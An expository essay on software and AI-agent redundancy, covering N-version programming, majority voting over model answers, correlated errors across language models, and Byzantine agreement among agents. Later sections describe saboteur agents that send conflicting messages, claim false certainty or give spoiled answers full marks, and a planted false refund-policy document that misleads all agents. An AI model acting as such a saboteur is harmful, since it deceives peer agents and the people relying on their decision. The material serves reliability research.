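Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that shared failures arise whenever some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers have no contact with each other.

Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input *x*. For any one input, two programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

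P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. As with repeated attempts at one task, a first failure suggests that the input is hard.

For example, suppose programs fail with probability 2.5% on the easiest 80% of inputs and 40% on the rest. The average failure rate is again 10%. The shared difficulty of the inputs alone raises the rate at which two programs both fail from 1% to 3.25%, and the rate at which a vote among three fails from 2.8% to 7.2%.

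Adding versions can make the vote worse. Suppose each version has a 60% chance of failing on 15% of inputs, and fails rarely enough on the rest that its average failure rate is 10%. A vote among three versions then fails on 9.8% of inputs, and a vote among five on 10.2%. With very many versions the rate approaches 15%, because the majority is nearly always wrong on the hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which seven is the best number of versions. They also prove that voting is on average at least as good as using one program if the chance of a version failing is no more than 50% on any input.

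In practice, nobody knows θ for a new task. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same pool of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if a manager deliberately makes the teams work differently, for instance by prescribing different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

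P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose half of all inputs test date handling and half test currency conversion. Method A fails on 18% of the date inputs and 2% of the currency inputs, and method B does the reverse, so both fail on 10% overall. Two programs written with method A fail together on 1.64% of inputs. A program written with method A and one written with method B fail together on only 0.36%, below the 1% expected if failures were independent.

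So common-mode failure is not inevitable, at least in theory. But Littlewood and colleagues report that when Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for real programs, it was positive for the Knight–Leveson data and negative only in a rather contrived case. The theoretical result also concerns pairs that fail only when both programs do, such as two programs that can each shut down a reactor. For three programs that vote, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods, and in some constructed cases three different methods do worse than one method used three times. Adding a less reliable method can also cancel the benefit of diversity.

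### The experiment repeated with coding agents

The main practical obstacle to N-version programming was paying for several teams, and coding agents largely remove it. They also make it easy to vary the model, harness and programming language.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with the original specification. They used 23 models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no program or one that crashed immediately.

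On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A difference this large is practically impossible by chance.

Most of these failures came from one geometric calculation. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 can contain them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The specification is ambiguous about how to compare certain angles, but the circle mistake looks more like a shared misconception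 about geometry.

Changing the language or the harness did not eliminate shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs written in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The researchers then formed all 17,296 possible triples and combined the outputs within each triple by vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a triple, and 11,844 triples (68%) never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

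The average is less impressive once the failures are separated by cause. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Of the 5,452 triples that failed at least once, 5,406 contain at least two of these programs, and two are enough to decide the vote. Voting reduced this shared fault's contribution to the average only from 157 failures to 131, while reducing the contribution of all other faults from 230 to almost zero.

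Much of the remaining improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. Without it, single programs would have averaged 173 failures and triples 123, a reduction of 29% instead of 66%.

This program also distorts the comparison with the 1986 experiment. With it included, joint failures were 3.7 times as common as expected among the agents' programs, compared with about ten times among the students'. Without it, the expected number falls from 115 to about 31 while the observed number stays at 429, so the ratio rises to 14 and the agents' programs no longer appear to fail more independently than the students'. The agents' programs did fail less often overall, but Shape of Code cautions that later experiments with people also found much lower error rates than the 1986 one, so the students may have been a weak comparison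 group.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

One specification is a narrow basis for general conclusions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and counted each of the rest as correct only if it passed every other test. Single programs were correct 88% of the time, votes among three programs 90%, and votes among five 91%.

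To judge how much diversity contributed, they divided the gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have produced. A value of 1 would mean that voting achieved everything independence promises. The result was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, so adding two versions made almost no difference. For three versions, it depended on what the programs had in common:

| Feature | Same for all three versions | Mixed |
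|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most. Prompting one model for unconventional solutions, as one of the prompt styles did, is a poor substitute for using a different model.

Programs that seemed to fail differently often had the same underlying fault. In one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored how the values were arranged.

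No combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS alone was correct 98% of the time, while the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. Voting on answers instead of programs can also do worse than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, a 2026 legal benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model.

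Because the baseline treats all tests as equally hard, the figure of 0.43 includes the effect that Eckhardt and Lee describe, so it cannot be used to tell how many of the joint failures came from shared misconceptions. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this. They analysed edge cases separately and found that joint failures were even more frequent there. They left out the largest frontier models and any problem that was too easy or too hard for most of the programs.

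Better models may still fail together. In this study, the stronger models had more distinctive failures, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

### How both results can hold

The two studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they measure different things. Ron and colleagues count failures per million inputs, and one very bad program can dominate that average. Nogueira and colleagues count programs that are correct on every test, so a program that fails once and one that fails thousands of times count the same.

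The results are close when measured in the second way. In the repeated experiment, 56% of single programs and 68% of triples never failed. A calculation from the published totals suggests that about 89% of triples would never have failed if the programs had failed independently. Voting therefore gained about 12 of a possible 33 percentage points, a fraction of 0.37, which is slightly less than the 0.43 that Nogueira and colleagues found.

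The studies also agree that no triple could have beaten the best single program, since 27 of the agents' programs never failed. These included all 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests, so combining them with programs from other harnesses could only have added risk.

But identifying the 27 took a million tests and a trusted reference program. A team with only the 200 acceptance tests would have seen all 48 programs pass. Even a program that fails on 1% of inputs, like the worst one, has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests. Voting therefore helps protect a team from choosing a bad program. A team that can measure quality reliably will often do better to find and use the best program.

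### Stopping when the programs disagree

Some of the oldest industrial uses of diverse software compared the outputs of two programs instead of taking a majority vote. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red when the programs disagreed, as Knight and Leveson describe.

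A voter that stopped and raised an alarm at any disagreement would also have caught many of the failures in the repeated experiment. Of the 5,406 triples in which at least two programs shared the circle fault, 4,590 had a third program without it. On nearly all of the 419 inputs, that third program would have given the right answer but been outvoted. In the other 816 triples, all three programs had the fault and would probably have agreed on a wrong answer.

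For the billing agent, this suggests having different models write two or three programs that calculate invoice totals, and holding any invoice on which they differ. A person can then check the few that are held. The programs have to round amounts the same way, or they will disagree about fractions of a cent. Holding output when programs disagree works less well for software that has to keep running, such as a flight control system, where stopping may itself be dangerous.

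N-version programming also does not protect against errors in the specification. If the written instructions give the wrong tax rate, every program will apply that rate and they will all agree on the wrong answer. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 partly because keeping the teams separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Littlewood and colleagues note that this communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

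## Majority voting over model answers

A harness can also vote on a single answer by putting the same question to one model several times, or to several models, and using the most common reply. Voting over repeated samples from one model reduces sampling noise, the part of the error that changes from one sample to the next. Voting across models may also reduce systematic error, if the models tend to make different mistakes.

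### What repeated samples can remove

Taking more samples makes a majority vote more likely to return the model's most frequent answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose the billing agent's model reads the amount on a blurred invoice correctly in 70% of samples, and every wrong sample gives the same wrong amount. A vote among 5 samples is right 84% of the time, and a vote among 25 is right 98% of the time. If a misleading ticket lowers the model's accuracy on another invoice to 30%, a vote among 5 samples is right 16% of the time, and a vote among 25 is right 2% of the time.

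Voting can therefore lower accuracy on hard questions. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples lowered a model's score on AIME-2025, a mathematics competition, from 70.0% to 56.7%. That is a difference of four problems out of 30, which may be partly due to chance.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models. The models checked facts, mathematical solutions, program code and answers to trick questions. Majority votes among three samples from the same model were barely better than single samples, so most errors in these tasks were systematic.

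### The effective number of votes

A simple formula measures how much correlated errors weaken a panel. Suppose each of *N* voters has the same error variance σ², and the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

(σ² / *N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Independent voters would have an average error with variance σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters that would do as well:

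*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

As *N* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured ρ for four small models on questions with two possible answers:

| Voters | ρ | Effective votes from 10 | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

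For samples from one model, ρ is also the share of the variation in errors that comes from differences between questions. At ρ = 0.68, more samples can average away only the remaining 32%.

Begin and colleagues also had copies of one model bet against each other in a simulated prediction market. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 agents, and a single agent reached 70%. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which probably made the agents' errors more correlated.

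Making the samples more varied helped somewhat. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered ρ from 0.85 to 0.54 and lowered accuracy by about two points. At 1.5, ρ fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%. Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered ρ from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy. Some of the correlation comes from preference optimisation, a stage that trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In one family of models, this stage alone raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80.

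The effective number describes the variance of an average and does not directly predict how often a majority is right. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that even this interpretation holds only if the voters have equal error variances. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every one of them. But voting cannot correct an error that every judge makes. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

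### MAKER: a million steps without an error

Repeated sampling from one model has had one spectacular success. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks to another peg one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed all of them without a mistake, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini. Their system, MAKER, has three parts:

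1. Decomposition: each model call makes one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the harness passes to the next call.
2. Voting: the harness samples replies until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. The full run used *k* = 3.
3. Discarding: the harness throws away any reply that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), and samples again.

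To see how reliable one step is, suppose each sample is right with probability *p* and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap the right and wrong votes. The result is an equally long sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The first sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it gives the overall odds of a right decision:

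P(step right) = *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If steps fail independently, the chance that all *s* steps are right is this value to the power *s*. For the 20-disk puzzle:

| Accuracy of one sample | No voting | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Practically 0 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 0.999 | Practically 0 | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

The method scales well because the *k* needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. When *p* is close to 1, each step takes little more than *k* samples.

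Voting after every move keeps the number of samples low. If each call made *m* moves, two replies would count as the same vote only if all *m* moves matched, and long replies rarely match. For a fixed *k*, the cost of the model calls rises by a factor of about 1/*p*^(*m* − 1). At *p* = 0.99, the factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and 150 for 500.

### Why MAKER discards suspect replies

Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. But long replies were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding them mattered mainly because the bad replies clustered on particular steps.

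The formula assumes the same *p* at every step, but a few less accurate steps can make a run likely to fail. Suppose *p* is 0.999 everywhere except on ten steps, where it is 0.6. The average accuracy falls by less than 0.0004 percentage points. But each of those ten steps has only a 77% chance of a right decision, and the chance of a perfect run falls from 99.9% to about 7%.

Meyerson and colleagues looked for correlated errors by counting the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors should have produced no more than one or two such cases in the whole run. Many more occurred when the software accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones, and discarding these replies removed some of the excess. A model that goes wrong early in a reply tends to ramble or break the format, so length and format are warning signs that are easy to check.

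One step still took 18 votes. In the wrong replies printed in the paper, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and chose the same illegal move. It wrote the resulting position in two different ways, and the harness, which required exact matches, happened to split the votes for that move between two candidates.

This was possible largely because of the puzzle. The prompt contained a correct strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each step was tiny and required only the current position. Each step also had exactly one right reply, and a program could compare replies character by character. That program could also have checked each move against the strategy, or made the move itself. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code solves the puzzle, but say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a very long plan. Reading the total from a clearly printed invoice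 resembles a MAKER step, but deciding whether a complaint deserves a refund does not.

### Errors that different models share

Voting across models helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but models from different developers can also share mistakes. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

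The Colombian law benchmark shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. Its 15 models answered 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right 84.3% of the time, which beat 11 of the models but not the best one. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Less accurate models also lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors don't explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model.

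*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* also reports that on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer but voting can't recover it. This figure proves little, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

In small panels, too, majority voting is often little or no better than the best single model. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every possible group of three from 30 models on 356 questions. The vote beat the group's best member in only 10% of cases. A team doesn't know for certain which model is best, so Kim also chose the best member on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. The vote then won in 19% of cases. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than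 the best single judge and took three times as many model calls.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compared ways of choosing among candidate answers to AIME-2024 problems. Consensus among several models scored 56.7%, while one model's majority over its own samples scored 36.7%. Different models can therefore correct errors that resampling one model does not. But Kim compared against the best available model, which is harder to beat than one model's own majority.

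### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) are far more optimistic in *The Six Sigma Agent*. Their system splits a task into small actions, gives each one to several models and takes the majority answer. They report that a majority vote of five agents, each wrong 5% of the time, is wrong only 0.11% of the time. Calling in up to 13 agents when a vote is contested is supposed to reduce this to 3.4 errors per million, the target of the Six Sigma method of quality control.

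According to the paper's appendix, these rates follow from the binomial formula, which assumes independent errors. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1 error per million, while 3.4 per million is the target. Confirming such a rate by experiment would take millions of graded actions.

The paper also has a formula for correlated errors. If a single agent errs with probability *p* and independent voting would fail with probability *P*, the failure rate is at most

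(1 − ρ) × *P* + ρ × *p*.

Patel and colleagues put the correlation ρ at 0.08 for models from different families, far below the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured on other tasks. Even so, the second term is 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. This is an upper bound, so the true rate may be lower, but Patel and colleagues' formula guarantees 3.4 errors per million only if ρ is below about 0.00005. They instead state that the system tolerates a correlation of 0.99, apparently because of an algebraic slip. At 0.99, the bound is 4.95%, almost the 5% error rate of a single agent.

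The rule for calling in more agents is also flawed. By default, the system accepts any answer with at least 60% of the votes, so if three of five agents give the same wrong answer, it accepts that answer without calling in more. If each agent independently errs on 5% of actions, three or more of the five are wrong on about 1,160 actions per million. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

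### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Researchers disagree about how much of this agreement shows that models are alike. Eckhardt and Lee's result for separately written programs also applies to models. If some questions are harder than others, models will be wrong together more often than their average error rates suggest, even if they err independently on each question.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards, allowing difficulty to vary by question. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Garg also co-wrote the 2025 study, so he was partly revising his own conclusion.

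The adjustment can also hide a real problem, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same misconception, the question counts as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement until they added models from other developers. In the larger data set, models still clustered by developer and family, so question difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the agreement. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible statistical model of independent voters can account for any amount of agreement.

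An engineer can ignore this dispute when judging whether a vote will work. If three models misread the same invoice, the vote is wrong whether the invoice was hard or the models had similar training. The vote's reliability depends on how often the models fail together on the team's own tasks. A correlation measured on a public benchmark may not hold for those tasks, because the mix of easy and hard questions is different.

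The dispute affects which remedy to choose. If the models fail together because an invoice is illegible, a better scan might help, but replacing one of the models won't. If the cause is that they come from the same family, a model from another family is worth trying. A team should also be careful about choosing models for their diversity, because Kim found that one common measure of diversity mostly identifies weak models, since models that make more errors have more chances to differ.

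### Comparing open-ended answers

The harness has to decide which answers are the same before it can count votes. This is easy for an amount or a multiple-choice option. But two correct programs or two good emails are almost never identical, so correct votes may be split among many different texts. In *DIANOIA*, voting over five samples gained only 2 percentage points on a set of programming tasks and 0.5 on a test of tool calls.

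Patel and colleagues use an embedding model to group answers by meaning, which is meant to recognise that "$5M" and "$5,000,000" are the same amount. But a high similarity score doesn't guarantee the same meaning. "The refund was approved" and "The refund was not approved" share nearly all their words and could end up in one group. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another model to judge whether two answers are equivalent, but its mistakes then affect the count.

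A safer method is to vote only on the parts that have to be exact. The billing agent can vote on the invoice number, the amount and whether to send a receipt, then let one model write the email. For programs, the harness can run each candidate on the same inputs and compare the results.

The harness can also examine the reasons for a disagreement instead of counting answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) split each agent's reasoning into steps and find the point where the agents diverge. An auditing model then compares the competing arguments at that point. With small models, this was on average about 3 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On a set of school mathematics problems, the auditor found the right answer in 65% of cases where the majority was wrong but a minority was right,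 which majority voting by definition always gets wrong. Like any model judge, the auditor may make the same mistake as the majority.

### When to vote, diversify or buy a check

A team can find out what voting would achieve by running the model five times on each of a few hundred past tasks with known answers. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of all samples. On 7% of tasks it is wrong every time, and the other 3 percentage points come from occasional errors on tasks it usually gets right. Voting among its samples cannot bring the error rate below 7%. A check that catches 80% of all errors would let through wrong answers in only 2% of samples, although the agent would need another way to finish the rejected tasks.

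| What the trial shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| Errors vary between samples, and answers are easy to compare | Vote among samples of one model |
| One model repeats its errors, but equally good models get those tasks right | Vote across these models |
| One model is clearly better than the rest | Use that model alone |
| All the models fail on the same tasks | Buy a check, or get better evidence |
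| Code or a trusted record can confirm the answer | Use the check, whatever a vote would achieve |

The vote must be on proposed actions, before any of them runs. If five samples each call the payment tool, the customer pays five times, so the harness should collect the proposals and execute only the winner.

A simple majority is also not always the right threshold. Wrongly approving a $3,000 refund may cost far more than wrongly sending it to a person, so the harness might require all five votes to approve it. If the panel only flags suspicious invoices for review, one vote may be enough. Li and Hai tested thresholds based on the relative severity of the two mistakes, using several severity ratios and questions they had not used to set the thresholds. On their scale, the average loss was 60.3 for majority voting and 52.5 for these thresholds. Accounting for correlation between models as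 well reduced it only to 50.8, so a team that knows how serious each mistake is can get most of the benefit without estimating correlations.

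## Byzantine agreement among agents

When a harness counts votes, all agents send their answers to one trusted program. Agents that belong to different companies may have no such program, so they must exchange messages and agree on a decision among themselves. A faulty agent can then tell one agent to issue a refund and another to refuse it.

### The Byzantine generals problem

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this situation as a story about an army. A commanding general sends an order, either attack or retreat, to several lieutenants. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions whatever the traitors do:

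- Agreement: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- Validity: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

If each general has his own opinion, the generals take turns as commander, and each sends his opinion to the others. All the loyal generals then have the same list of opinions and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

The messages are unsigned, so a traitor can misreport what someone else said. But every message sent arrives intact, and the receiver knows who sent it and notices if an expected message is missing.

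Three generals can't guarantee Byzantine agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the commander's order to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, which violates agreement.

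The same limit applies to larger groups. Suppose some method let 3*f* generals cope with *f* traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of *f* generals. One traitor among the three would control only *f* parts, so the method would still work. But no method lets three generals cope with one traitor, so coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals.

Four generals can reach agreement even if one is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of his three reports. If one lieutenant is a traitor, the other two each have at least two correct reports. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants end up with the same three reports, so they make the same decision. This takes nine messages. With seven generals and up to two traitors, the lieutenants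 also have to relay reports of reports, which takes 156 messages.

Unforgeable signatures remove the limit. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other and follow a default rule they agreed on beforehand. This works only if message delays have a known maximum, which language model agents may not have because their response times vary widely. Without a known maximum, protocols need 3*f* + 1 participants even with signatures.

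### Four agents and a false document

Suppose a customer wants a refund 60 days after a purchase. The company allows refunds for 30 days, but all four agents handling the request have read a false document that says 90. They use the four-general method to share their opinions and then take a majority vote:

| Question | All four agents are honest | One agent is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Do the honest agents make the same decision? | Yes | Yes |
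| Is the decision correct? | No, they issue the refund | No, they issue the refund |
| Can a saboteur split the honest agents or reverse their decision? | There is no saboteur | No, the three honest votes prevail |

The protocol works as designed, and the company pays a refund that it doesn't owe. If the saboteur voted against the refund, it would be right, but the others would overrule it.

Lamport and colleagues recognised this limit. They wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They also noted that a faulty input device can supply meaningless values, and that a solution guarantees only that all processors use the same value. For important inputs, they recommended several separate devices, such as multiple radars in a missile defence system. The four agents, by contrast, have only one source for the refund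 policy.

A stricter voting rule would not help. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) compares two cases with identical votes and signatures, where the proposed action is valid in only one. A rule based only on votes has to treat both cases the same way. Guaranteeing correct decisions requires something more, such as a trusted verifier, independent evidence or a justified limit on how many honest agents can be wrong at the same time.

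### Can agents agree on a number?

Agreement is itself difficult for some models. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of these numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, every agent proposed a number, explained its choice and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

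In 600 runs without a saboteur, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Telling the agents that saboteurs might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. Adding real saboteurs to eight honest agents reduced success further, mostly because the groups ran out of time, and they rarely settled on an invalid number.

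Ordinary code could solve the version without saboteurs in one round, for example by having every agent announce its number and then adopt the lowest. The saboteurs were also weaker than Byzantine generals because they had to send everyone the same message. Both models are small by current standards, and the large gap between them suggests that stronger models would do better.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested a similar game with 15 honest agents running an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. With two saboteurs, success ranged from 0% to 80% in small tests with different settings. They then used code to filter out the highest and lowest proposals before the honest agents saw them, removing as many from each end as there were saboteurs. Success rose to 100% in every test with two saboteurs. Overestimating the number of saboteurs did no harm in these tests.

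### Six faulty agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its protocol works when six out of seven agents (85.7%) are Byzantine. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence score. Agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

The six Byzantine agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside one GPT-4o-mini. They answered as well as they could, with no attempt to deceive. Each test had ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones did not.

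In one version, the agents stated their own confidence. The group answered nine or ten of the ten mathematics questions correctly, depending on how the agents were connected, but only two to four of the ten safety questions. On the mathematics questions, 59% to 70% of individual answers were already correct before the agents communicated, so far fewer than 85.7% were wrong.

In the other version, a small classifier estimated confidence from the model's internal state. The researchers had trained it on answers labelled right or wrong, so it was in effect an answer checker. Only one of the seven agents was right at the start, but the group answered all ten questions correctly in both tests. This shows that a good checker can pick out one right answer among seven, although a perfect score on ten questions is also consistent with a true success rate of about 70%.

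### Scoring confidence on the receiving side

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, criticise the confidence-weighted protocol for assuming that Byzantine agents report their confidence honestly. A real saboteur could claim to be certain. In their alternative, each agent uses its own model to score the answers it receives. It then discards up to a fixed number of answers that score lower than its own, starting with the worst, and revises its answer using the rest.

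They compared the two protocols in groups of seven. In the first two tests below, the group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one saboteur. In the third, it had four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three saboteurs. The saboteurs gave a weak model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0. The figures are the shares of problems on which the final majority was right, with ranges for different network layouts:

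| Test | Self-reported confidence | Receiver's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from the MATH benchmark | 35–43% | 79–80% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT-25, another mathematics competition | 10% | 93% |

The results strongly support the criticism of self-reported confidence but are weaker evidence for the new protocol. On the MATH problems, the group did about as well as one strong agent alone. On HMMT-25, all four strong agents had the right answer to every problem at the start, so a majority vote would have scored 100%. The exchange lowered this to 93% and took 91 model calls per problem.

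Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs agents that judge answers reliably, because an overconfident agent may discard correct answers. They tested only one kind of attack. In the refund case, all four agents would score the wrong answer highly because they have read the same document.

### A design without a leader

Some protocols for agents have a leader propose an answer for the others to vote on. A bad leader can force the group to start again, and the group may accept a mediocre proposal when another agent has a better answer. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) removes the leader. Worker agents answer in parallel, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as logical consistency. The system combines each answer's scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. A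 minority of extreme scores can't move this point very far. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

On 100 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, this design got 71 right, compared with 64 for a leader that needs two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one that needs a majority. But the researchers did not run the leader-based protocols on these questions. They assumed the leader's answer would have a certain rank among the workers' answers, such as the middle one for majority voting, so part of the gap follows from this assumption. This design took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of the number of saboteurs, while the leader-based designs took longer with each consecutive bad leader.

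Jo and Park tested resistance to sabotage by adding evaluators that gave a spoiled answer full marks and honest answers zero. With eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer against six saboteurs but failed against seven. The test used only one question, and the spoiled answer was easy to recognise because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. The honest evaluators were worse at spotting an ordinary mistake, and scored one wrong answer from an honest worker higher than two correct ones.

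### Fault rates above one third

Several of these systems tolerated more than a third of their agents being faulty, but none of them contradicts the classical bound:

| Source | What the faulty participants do | Faulty share tolerated | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport and colleagues | Anything, including sending conflicting messages | Less than 1/3 | Agreement and validity in every case |
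| Anand and Pappas | Propose very high or very low numbers | More than 1/3 | Honest agents end with the same number |
| Zheng and colleagues | Give a weaker model's answers | 6 of 7 | The group's answer is right |
| Lee and colleagues | Give a weaker model's answers and claim certainty | 3 of 7 | The majority's answer is right |
| Jo and Park | Give a spoiled answer full marks | 6 of 14 evaluators | The system chooses a right answer |

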